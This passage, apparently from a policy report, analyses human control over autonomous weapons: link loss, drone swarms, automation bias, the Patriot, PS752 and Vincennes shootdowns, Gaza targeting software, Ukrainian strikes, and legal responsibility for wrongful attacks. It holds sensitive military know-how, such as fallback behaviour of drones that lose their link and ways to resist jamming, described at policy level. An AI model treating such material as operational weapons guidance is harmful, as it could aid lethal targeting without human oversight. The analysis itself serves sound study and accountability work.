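The operator of a ship's gun is on the same ship, but a drone's operator may be many kilometres away and depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. If the link fails with a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack because it cannot receive approval. If it fails with a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead and the operator cannot veto it, so the human is now out of the loop. Designers can prevent this by making the weapon stop when it loses contact. If the human was already out of the loop, losing the link does not change how the weapon decides to attack.

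A jammer can therefore disable the most tightly controlled weapons, which gives armies a reason to buy drones that keep operating without a link. Depending on its design, a drone that loses its link might fly home, circle until the link returns, continue towards a target that a human has already chosen, or look for a new one. Just Security gives two examples of the third option. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups, and the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal. As with a fire-and-forget missile, a human authorised the attack but could no longer call it off.

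Looking for a new target is different, because no human has authorised an attack on that target. The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya's civil war, is mainly about whether it did this. A UN report in 2021 described attacks on convoys and retreating forces without a data connection between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this. The lack of a connection doesn't settle the question, because somebody could have picked the targets beforehand.

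American rules from 2012 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost its link would not select and attack new targets by itself. The matching paragraph of the 2023 Directive omits this requirement. Even so, a drone designed to select and attack targets by itself when the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it seems to need senior approval unless another exemption applies.

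German parliamentary researchers set a stricter standard, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Rechtliche Risiken beim Einsatz von Kamikazedrohnen*. They think it is not enough for a soldier to define the target and launch the weapon. It also matters whether anyone can still intervene, because civilians may enter the danger area after launch. If no one can, they think international humanitarian law permits autonomous weapons only in very limited circumstances, such as in remote deserts or on the high seas. Ismar's *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei „Kamikazedrohnen“* quotes their view that weapons without a continuous link pose a "special challenge" for human control. The German armed forces signed contracts with three manufacturers for loitering munitions in 2026.

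Taken literally, this standard could also cover ordinary weapons, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two, roughly where the crew aimed it, whereas a loitering munition may search for hours. The time between the last human check and impact is probably a better guide to the risk than the state of the link.

### One operator and forty drones

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate and divide up the work. According to Just Security, Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, describes teams of drones under a single human operator. The workload problem is therefore part of the design.

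Suppose 40 drones each find a target within the same minute and a proper check takes ten seconds. The operator can check six targets in that minute. With a human in the loop, the other 34 drones wait, and their targets may get away. The operator could approve all 40 at once, but she would not have looked at most of the targets, so *a* would be close to 1.

With a human on the loop, *v* cannot exceed 6 in 40, or 0.15, even if she catches every error among the six. At *e* = 5%, at least 4.25% of the nominations end in a wrong attack, compared with 2.5% on the calm watch. A button that stops the entire swarm would help only if she notices a problem, and it would stop the valid attacks too. With the human out of the loop, the size of the swarm does not change the human's part, but one bad setting affects forty warheads.

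The decision to launch a swarm can also be out of date by the time the swarm reaches its target. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The order seems to fit the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, because a human chose a specific group. But when the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 30 km/h, a tank could be 10 km from where the aircraft saw it. The Directive does not make clear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

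If an operator approves an attack by forty drones on a particular tank formation, the human is in the loop for that attack. Once the drones can no longer distinguish that formation's tanks from others in the area, they are selecting targets themselves, and the level of control depends on whether someone can still stop them. If jamming cuts off half the swarm, a stop order may reach only the other half, which would leave the operator on the loop for twenty drones and out of the loop for the rest.

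## Does a human in or on the loop really control the weapon?

Whether the person really controls the weapon depends on the conditions they work in, and those conditions were poor in the best-documented failures. Much of the evidence comes from air defence, where armed forces have used supervised automation for decades and investigators have reconstructed individual mistakes in detail.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

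Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait. As the second jet began its descent, the screen of an American Patriot battery showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired and shot down the jet, killing both airmen aboard.

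The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes faults at almost every step. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on missile types from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them. The jet's transponder had failed without the aircrew knowing. A second, unencrypted code could have identified the jet, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

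The crew had followed their rules of engagement but still killed two allies. US Central Command found no negligence and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). The crew had a minute to decide. The computer had classified the object as a missile, and they had almost no other information to check this against.

In the British account, the Patriot crew was in the loop because they launched the missile. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) says that the United States used Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars, which would put the crew on the loop. The difference may not have mattered much for the Tornado, since the Patriot crew depended on the same classification in either mode.

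On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Less is public about what the crew saw and how long they had. Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue* that the Army's investigation had kept the circumstances secret. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar had locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

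The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot's operating method was a poor match for this war. The method was largely automatic and relied on operators trusting the software, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. That makes 41 false alarms against nine real missiles, so an operator who has learned to trust the missile symbol would be wrong about four times in five. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but crews did see false targets. Bode and Watts quote Riggs, who accompanied Patriot batteries during the war, on ballistic missiles that appeared on the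 screens but sometimes did not exist.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, a rate that the US Army called unacceptable, though this was about one hit for every 20,000 friendly sorties. The Board also judged the missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements with missiles definitely worked, the ninth probably did, and none of the Iraqi missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board still recommended more operator involvement and control, because it expected missiles and aircraft to come at the same time in future wars.

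### Flight PS752

The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner on 8 January 2020 seems to have mistaken it for a missile without a computer classifying it as one.

Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on the highest alert for a counter-attack. The crew of one Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile system on a vehicle, had recently moved it and failed to realign it with north. According to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), this caused a 107-degree error in the direction of whatever the radar tracked. An airliner that had just left Tehran's international airport therefore looked like a hostile aircraft or missile heading for the city.

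Janes, citing the Iranian report, writes that the crew tried to notify the coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the target, but the message did not get through. Procedure required them to hold fire in that case. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes the Iranian finding that the operator classified the target as a threat himself and fired without receiving an answer. He kept tracking the aircraft and fired a second missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). All 176 people on board died. The airliner had done nothing unusual, and its transponder was working.

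Bode and Watts say the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The Iranian timeline includes an attempted call and a wait for the reply, which suggests that the operator had rather longer. It is also uncertain which mode the Tor was in. Bode and Watts think it was probably manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the automatic mode should not have confused the two.

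If they are right, a human was in the loop and the default was "no attack", since the weapon needed an operator to fire it and the operator was supposed to get the centre's approval first. Neither safeguard prevented the attack, because the operator decided that waiting was more dangerous than firing.

Iran's account concentrates on the operator's decisions. A Canadian forensic team disagreed in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, arguing that his superiors should have noticed such a large misalignment and that a working command would have prevented the shootdown. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought too much traffic might have overloaded the command system. The operator may therefore have been unable to reach the person who was supposed to have the final say.

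### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Two accidents cannot show whether such problems are common. Bode, then at the University of Southern Denmark, and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range systems such as Phalanx, 11 that defend a wider area, including Patriot, and six against ballistic missiles. For each system, they described which functions the machine performs and how upgrades have changed this. Where they could find the data, they also recorded how fast the system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once.

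Several of the short-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's S-400, a long-range system, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in six seconds. They conclude that decades of upgrades have turned operators from active controllers into supervisors whose job is minimal but impossibly complex, and that human control has become meaningless in some situations.

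They also argue that militaries have come to accept this without debating it. Since 1987, for example, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but no one has defined the phrase. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, observed that a "warm body" at the console can satisfy the rule.

The catalogue is better evidence of what the weapons can do than of how people use them. Bode and Watts relied on public material, much of it from manufacturers and defence ministries, which have reasons to exaggerate or play down a weapon's abilities and rarely publish failed tests. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so readers usually can't tell whether a system that can fire in six seconds is often allowed to, and it may seldom be. Bode and Watts call their entries indicative, not definite.

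The response time measures how fast the weapon can act, which may differ greatly from the time its crew has. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The detailed cases in the study are all disasters. They exclude engagements that an operator correctly stopped, so nobody can calculate from them how often supervision works.

### Human error and machine error

One of those disasters also supports the opposite argument, that people need more help from machines. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending, and they mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The captain fired four minutes after the airliner first appeared on the radar.

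Aegis also contributed to the error. It had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, and the captain did not know this. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, did not have Aegis but received the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft did not behave like a fighter. Better automation, a simpler display or a calmer crew might each have prevented the error on the Vincennes.

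Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* accepts that automation can reduce human error but warns that it introduces new types of error. Patriot's mistakes were among these new types, because every battery that ran the software used the same broad criteria.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accident investigators can rarely tell what the same crew would have done without the computer's advice. Experiments can, at the price of realism.

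The largest study in this field is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It tested a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries on identification tasks in a national security setting, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The tasks varied in difficulty, and the decision aid was described as a human or an AI, and as highly competent or less so.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the aid was said to be. If soldiers react the same way, a short introductory course could make things worse by moving recruits from distrust to too much trust. But the respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and no lives depended on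 their choices.

A smaller study, *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), simulated the decision to kill. Holbrook and colleagues showed volunteers a rapid series of images marked as friend or enemy. The volunteers then had to remember which was which and decide whether a drone should fire. After each first answer, a robot gave advice that was in fact random. When the advice contradicted their answer, most people changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, no better than guessing.

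Those volunteers had reason to be unsure, because the images had flashed by too fast to remember well. Operators at a radar screen are often unsure for similar reasons. A common remedy for automation bias is to ask people to form their own view first. The result suggests that this is not enough if they can change their view after receiving the machine's advice. We can't infer from it how trained crews would respond to an aid whose record they know.

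### Gaza

In Israel's war in Gaza, the problem arose with software that only recommends targets. The magazine +972 described two such systems in November 2023 and April 2024. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and was wrong in about 10% of cases. They said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

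The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it was lawful.

The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the records that would settle the dispute. If their account is accurate, a human was in the loop for every attack, but the check would have missed most men whom the software had wrongly marked. This would be a clear case of the third level on Sharkey's scale, where a person approves a target that a program has selected. Commanders could have allowed more time to check each name on the list than defence against an incoming missile permits, although the chance to strike a particular person may pass quickly.

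### Ukraine

In Ukraine, software called Avengers searches drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide which to strike with scarce munitions, and Ukrainian officials stress that the software filters information and does not replace human judgment. But the article warns that exhausted analysts may start to "rubber-stamp" targets they cannot really re-evaluate, and says this has already happened in Gaza.

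Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. One person could not check that many properly, but a team of analysts could share the work. At five minutes each, the checks take 1,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 25 people. At half an hour each, they take 150 people. Proper review therefore needs enough staff, and the volume alone does not prove that it isn't happening. Ukraine is short of staff, however, with its frontline units operating at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength.

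Jamming also cuts pilots off from their drones. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes two responses. Some Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable for kilometres, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control to the end unless someone cuts the cable. Others steer themselves over the last stretch to the target, without the pilot's control.

A former Pentagon official, whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09, argues in War on the Rocks that jamming in Ukraine shows why forces need AI-enabled weapons. Forces can also use cables to protect the link, at least over short distances.

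The humanitarian argument for some of this automation is strong. One Ukrainian brigade reportedly lost up to 70% of its drone operators in one week, so moving operators away from the front, or doing without them, saves lives. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could cause more civilian and military casualties than letting the interceptors fire under rules set in advance. The argument is much more convincing for Octopus, whose targets are drones, than for software that helps choose which people to attack.

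### When approval or a veto works

More time helps only if the operator can learn something while waiting. The British investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, three minutes passed between the first classification and the jet's destruction, so a short delay might have been possible. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the crew.

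The operator also needs information from a source independent of the recommendation. A second check using the same radar and software will usually repeat the mistake. An infrared camera, which the maker of the French Crotale system has added, can show whether a radar dot is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. A data link to other radars can also provide a separate check, but the Defense Science Board found that American systems shared far less information than people assumed, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Board also wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, so that crews would have reason to doubt an apparent missile inside one.

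Training has to cover the machine's failures as well as the enemy's weapons. The British investigators considered the Patriot crew fully trained, but the training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the US Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at following all air traffic. According to Bode and Watts, the Army had become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced crews' training and experience. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training.

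The automation conundrum that Puscas describes seems to have contributed to the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, in which Army researchers identified operators' lack of vigilance as a key factor. Operators therefore need enough real work to stay alert, but not so many targets that they can't check each one. Hawley, who worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* that he has become less optimistic that such automation can be used safely.

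Crews cannot arrange most of this themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a weapon. The group wants certification before the government awards a contract, so that officials and Congress know where the system is likely to fail. A better radio or a new training course can still help later, as the Patriot case suggests, but it is hard to add a camera or give operators ten more seconds if the weapon was not designed to allow it.

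Finally, an operator must be able to refuse without expecting to be punished or killed as a result, which is difficult to guarantee in war. In May 1987 the captain of an American frigate, USS Stark, held fire on an Iraqi jet that his ship had observed for an hour. The jet hit the Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to shoot under its rules of engagement, and 14 months after the attack on the Stark, the Vincennes destroyed the airliner. After 2003, by contrast, the Army required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives before the crew can get permission.

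## Who answers for a wrongful attack at each level?

Nobody faced charges after a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado, although by the British account a human had launched the missile. Having a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake. There are four kinds of responsibility to consider, each requiring different proof: an individual's criminal guilt, a commander's responsibility for crimes by subordinates, the state's responsibility, and the weapon maker's liability.

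Suppose a brigade sends an armed drone to attack supply lorries on a road behind enemy lines. The software mistakes a bakery's lorry for an army one, and the drone destroys it and kills the driver. The major sent the drone at dusk, although he had read in a test report that the software often makes this mistake then. Depending on the level of control, a sergeant approves each attack, watches and can stop an attack, or has no part after launch.

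### Individual guilt

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove both an act and a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, the likely charges are intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A soldier who honestly mistook a civilian lorry for a military one usually has a defence, even if she was careless.

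If the sergeant is in the loop, the prosecutor knows that she approved the attack on this lorry and when. A recording of her screen may show whether the bakery's name was legible and how long she looked. She is guilty if she knew that the lorry was civilian and approved the attack anyway.

If the sergeant was on the loop, she did not order the attack, so the case against her depends on her failure to stop it. The prosecutor must show that she had a duty to intervene, realised in time what the lorry was, and had a working stop button. If she was checking a different target then, she did not know about the lorry and has probably committed no war crime.

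With the human out of the loop, nobody considered the lorry. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) points out that people who activate an autonomous weapon may not know what or whom it will strike, or exactly where and when. The prosecutor therefore has to prove what the major intended or knew at launch. This is easy if he knew that the road carried only civilian traffic, but much harder if he expected army lorries, remembered the test report and hoped nothing would go wrong.

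### Command responsibility

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is guilty as an individual. Command responsibility covers crimes he did not order. The prosecutor must prove that subordinates under his effective control committed a crime, that he knew or should have known about it, and that he failed to prevent or punish it.

A commander is liable as a superior only if a subordinate commits a crime. If the sergeant in the loop approves attacks on lorries she knows are civilian, and the major watches the recordings and does nothing, he is liable. If she made an honest mistake, he is not liable as her superior, however badly he trained her. If she is on the loop, the prosecutor must first prove that her failure to stop the attack was itself a crime.

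With an out-of-the-loop drone, no human subordinate chose the lorry. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that the drone cannot take the subordinate's place, because a machine has no state of mind and so cannot commit a crime. Even if the law ignored this, the commander might have been unable to foresee the attack or stop it in time, and punishing the machine afterwards would make no sense.

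Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, seems undecided about command responsibility. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), he writes that it fails for autonomous weapons because it presupposes a human hierarchy, but he later recommends it as a key mechanism and holds that commanders who deploy a weapon with serious, foreseeable defects in its targeting can be liable for war crimes. His argument for liability is more convincing as a theory of individual guilt than as one of command responsibility. The major decided to launch the drone himself, so a prosecutor who has the test report doesn't need to treat the drone as his subordinate.

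### The state

A state can be responsible for a wrongful attack even if no individual is guilty. The claimant has to show that conduct attributable to the state breached one of its international obligations. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. According to SIPRI, this responsibility covers any violation of international humanitarian law, while individuals are criminally liable only for serious violations. A state can also be responsible before the weapon is used, for example if it skipped the weapons review.

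The level of control makes little difference to whether an attack counts as the state's conduct. Mako writes in a post for the Lieber Institute that it is difficult to attribute a machine's unpredictable actions to a state when no human gave specific directions. But soldiers chose to send the drone to that road, and their choice is the state's conduct at every level of control.

The level does change how the claimant proves a breach. If the brigade took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake, the attack may have been lawful, in which case the state owes no reparation. The parties will argue about what the sergeant could have seen if she approves each attack, but if nobody controls the drone after launch, they will argue about whether anyone should have used that software on that road at dusk.

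Even a good case may never reach a judge, because state immunity will often block the driver's family from suing and the army can classify the software and its training data. SIPRI's researchers wrote for the ICRC (2023) that states already have a duty to prevent and suppress violations, and that the policy debate's superficial treatment of these rules was a major gap.

### The maker

Prosecutors could charge an engineer who deliberately built the drone to kill civilians. A claim for compensation is more realistic, but the family must usually prove that a defect in the drone caused the death.

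With the sergeant in the loop, the company will reply that she made the final decision. With her on the loop, a confusing alert or a slow stop button might count as a defect. With her out of the loop, the software's targeting leads directly to the death, so the company can no longer blame her. But Human Rights Watch expects a defect to be hard to prove, because the code is complex, there may be no similar weapon to compare the drone with, and a civilian's death does not show that the drone malfunctioned.

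In the United States, the claim would probably fail before a court reached these questions. A contractor is generally immune if it built the weapon to the government's specifications without deliberately misleading the military, or if the claim concerns acts in wartime. The military is also immune from claims over combat activities and acts abroad.

For the bakery lorry, the four kinds of responsibility work out roughly as follows:

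| Who | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant | War crime if she knew that the lorry was civilian | War crime if she knew, had a duty to stop the drone and could have done so | Nothing, unless she helped to plan or launch the attack |
| Major | War crime if he ordered an attack he knew to be unlawful; command responsibility if he tolerated her crimes | The same, and possibly guilt for choosing automatic mode despite the test report | Possibly guilt for launching despite the report; command responsibility is doubtful |
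| State | Breach if the brigade did not do everything feasible to check the lorry | Breach if supervision was too weak for a road with civilian traffic | Breach if the limits set before launch were inadequate |
| Maker | Compensation for a defect, unless the sergeant's approval counts as the real cause | Compensation for a defect in the software, the alert or the stop button | Compensation for a defect in the software |

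The test report is the most important document in the case when the sergeant has no part in the attack, but it is background evidence when she approves each attack, because she could have corrected the software's mistake.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers and lawyers think that for certain killings by autonomous weapons, no amount of evidence would produce a responsible person. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow applied it to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), and Human Rights Watch worked out a legal version in 2015. Together, their argument runs like this:

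1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a killing only if they could control or foresee it.
2. Once an autonomous weapon is operating, neither its programmers nor its commander can control or foresee which targets it will choose.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible when the weapon chooses wrongly.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible either, because it has no intentions and punishment means nothing to it.
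5. So nobody is responsible for the killing.
6. It is wrong to fight with weapons whose wrongful killings nobody can answer for, so states should not use them.

Matthias argued that when a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its maker gradually loses the ability to predict what it will do, and so loses the control that would justify blame. Sparrow argued that someone must be answerable for deaths in war. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them, and whose commanders do not control each act.

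Human Rights Watch accepts that a person who deliberately misuses such a weapon could be guilty, but expects most cases not to involve deliberate misuse. It rejects paying victims without establishing fault as a substitute for accountability, because this neither punishes nor deters. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* reports widespread agreement in the UN talks that a machine cannot bear responsibility. States there also want humans to remain responsible for decisions to use force.

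The second premise is the weakest. The major could foresee that the drone would sooner or later hit a civilian lorry, even if he could not foresee that it would hit this one. In the earlier example of a munition searching for lorries, the chance of at least one mistake in two hours was 19%. Over ten such missions it rises to 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A commander who knows these figures and keeps launching is reckless, because he is taking a risk with other people's lives.

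Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which includes awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing of a 19% risk per mission probably falls short of that. The Rome Statute may therefore leave a gap in legal responsibility even where someone is morally responsible, and lawmakers could close it by making reckless use of such weapons a crime.

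Another reply is that the state remains liable whatever the machine does. This answers the claim that nobody is responsible, provided that the attack broke the law. Human Rights Watch still wants individuals held accountable, because the prospect of prison may deter a commander more than that of his government paying compensation. SIPRI treats state and individual responsibility as complementary, since one unlawful attack can give rise to both.

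Commanders already answer for weapons whose effects they cannot fully predict. An artillery officer does not know where each shell will land, but he is expected to know how widely shells scatter and to keep them away from a school. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places artificial intelligence in the long history of weapons that distance soldiers from the harm they do. It argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. For example, an army that buys a drone that keeps no record of its targeting has chosen to go without that evidence.

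The comparison with artillery has limits. Gunners can measure the scatter of shells on a range, and it stays much the same in war. A classifier's error rate in tests may be a poor guide to how it performs on a new road, in smoke, or against vehicles the enemy has disguised. The less the tests resemble the battlefield, the less the commander knows about the risk. Responsibility is also more widely spread. GIGA, a German research institute, notes that the law places responsibility on the commander who authorises deployment, but that no single commander can account for everything the other people involved have done.

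The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller rejects the gap argument by comparing machines' mistakes with human ones. The Tornado case supports him to some extent, because a human mistake led to no punishment there either. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that this is a false contest, since many armed forces are combining humans and machines, and warns that responsibility may be misplaced.

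The replies probably narrow the gap without closing it. If everyone took reasonable care and a civilian still died, there may be no culprit, but that is also true of ordinary artillery. The case is harder when a programmer, a tester, a buyer and a commander each made a small mistake, none bad enough for a conviction. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, argues for a mechanism that could assign accountability for deaths from autonomous weapons. Mako would require weapons to keep logs and divide responsibility in advance among programmers, manufacturers and commanders.

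### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

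The sergeant could easily become one. If she is in the loop, her approval is on record, while the decisions that left her with 20 seconds and a blurred picture are in procurement files and staffing plans. If she is on the loop, her superiors can say that she had a button to stop the attack and did not press it. Automation bias makes this worse, because she has to answer for trusting software whose design encouraged her to trust it.

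The phrase "human in the loop" can encourage this way of thinking. DiNapoli writes that it gives people some comfort that humans are ultimately accountable, and quotes an IBM page that recommends the approach for this purpose. He objects that the phrase sets no minimum for the human's contribution. A force could therefore satisfy it by appointing someone to take the blame.

The loss of Flight PS752 shows why such cases are hard to judge. The operator broke procedure by firing, so he was more than a scapegoat, but an inquiry that stops with him does not explain why he couldn't reach the coordination centre. The Patriot crew were not made scapegoats, but nobody higher up faced charges either.

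### The swarm near Bakhmut

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already deployed. One of its examples is Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps chose in July 2026. Bullfrog automatically aims guns at drones, but aiming a gun is not the same as firing it without a human. Two reported attacks in Ukraine are better tests of the gap argument.

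In 2024, according to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in a mode that let them search for targets and attack by themselves. He told New Scientist that there was no connection to the drones and no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which relays the interview, reports that drones with human pilots later inspected the area and that the victims seemed to be "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

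If this account is accurate, the human was out of the loop. But it depends on one man who sells drone technology, and the deaths were inferred from what the later drones found. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls it the most concrete confirmation so far of a machine killing on its own decision, but adds "if true".

The attack may also have been lawful. Enemy soldiers and military lorries are legitimate targets, so attacking them is not in itself wrongful. There is doubt because Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw. A soldier trying to surrender, a medic or a civilian would have been in the same danger, and nobody could have called the drones off. If one of them had died, an investigator would have had to ask what the people who launched the swarm knew about the area, as in the major's case.

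Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. If that prohibition already applied in 2024, whoever approved the test may have broken it, even if every victim was a soldier. Small Wars Journal raises the question of whether the programmer, the commander or the government that permitted the test would be responsible. If officials had authorised the test, the state would be the easiest of the three to hold to account.

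### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The main account is the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that near the station it selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before reaching its target.

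The evidence is stronger than for Bakhmut, but most of it comes from one side of the war. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the wrecked drones, which suggested that no pilot was flying them. They also said the computer was unencrypted, so they could read which objects it had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers in recovered drones were its Jetson Orin model. This identifies the hardware but does not show how the drone chose its target on 6 July. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

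How autonomous the attack was depends on what counts as the target. The human was out of the loop if the target was a particular propane tank. If the target was the petrol station, a human had chosen it before launch, and the drone only picked the point of impact. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category allows a munition similar freedom within a formation of battle tanks that a human has chosen.

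For criminal guilt, the choice of the petrol station matters more than the choice of the tank. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps. If they are right, and the Russian army did not target the station for its military value, the people who planned the flight intentionally attacked a civilian object. That is a war crime under existing law, and they cannot excuse it by saying that software chose the tank. Russia would also be responsible, because its forces sent the drone.

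The strike is therefore a weak example of the responsibility gap. The difficulty is identifying the planners and bringing them to court. Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in January 2025, so the court can prosecute war crimes committed in Zaporizhzhia, but it doesn't hold trials without the accused. The unencrypted computer may have left better evidence of intent than an ordinary shell. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for international rules for such forensic investigations, so that investigators can tell a deliberate attack on civilians from a negligent one.

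### When nobody was in control

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, uses both cases to argue that governments are neglecting enforcement. According to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), he published his argument as a CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Much of the debate there is about requiring meaningful human control, but he finds that current proposals do not deal with weapons that operate without it where nobody is watching.

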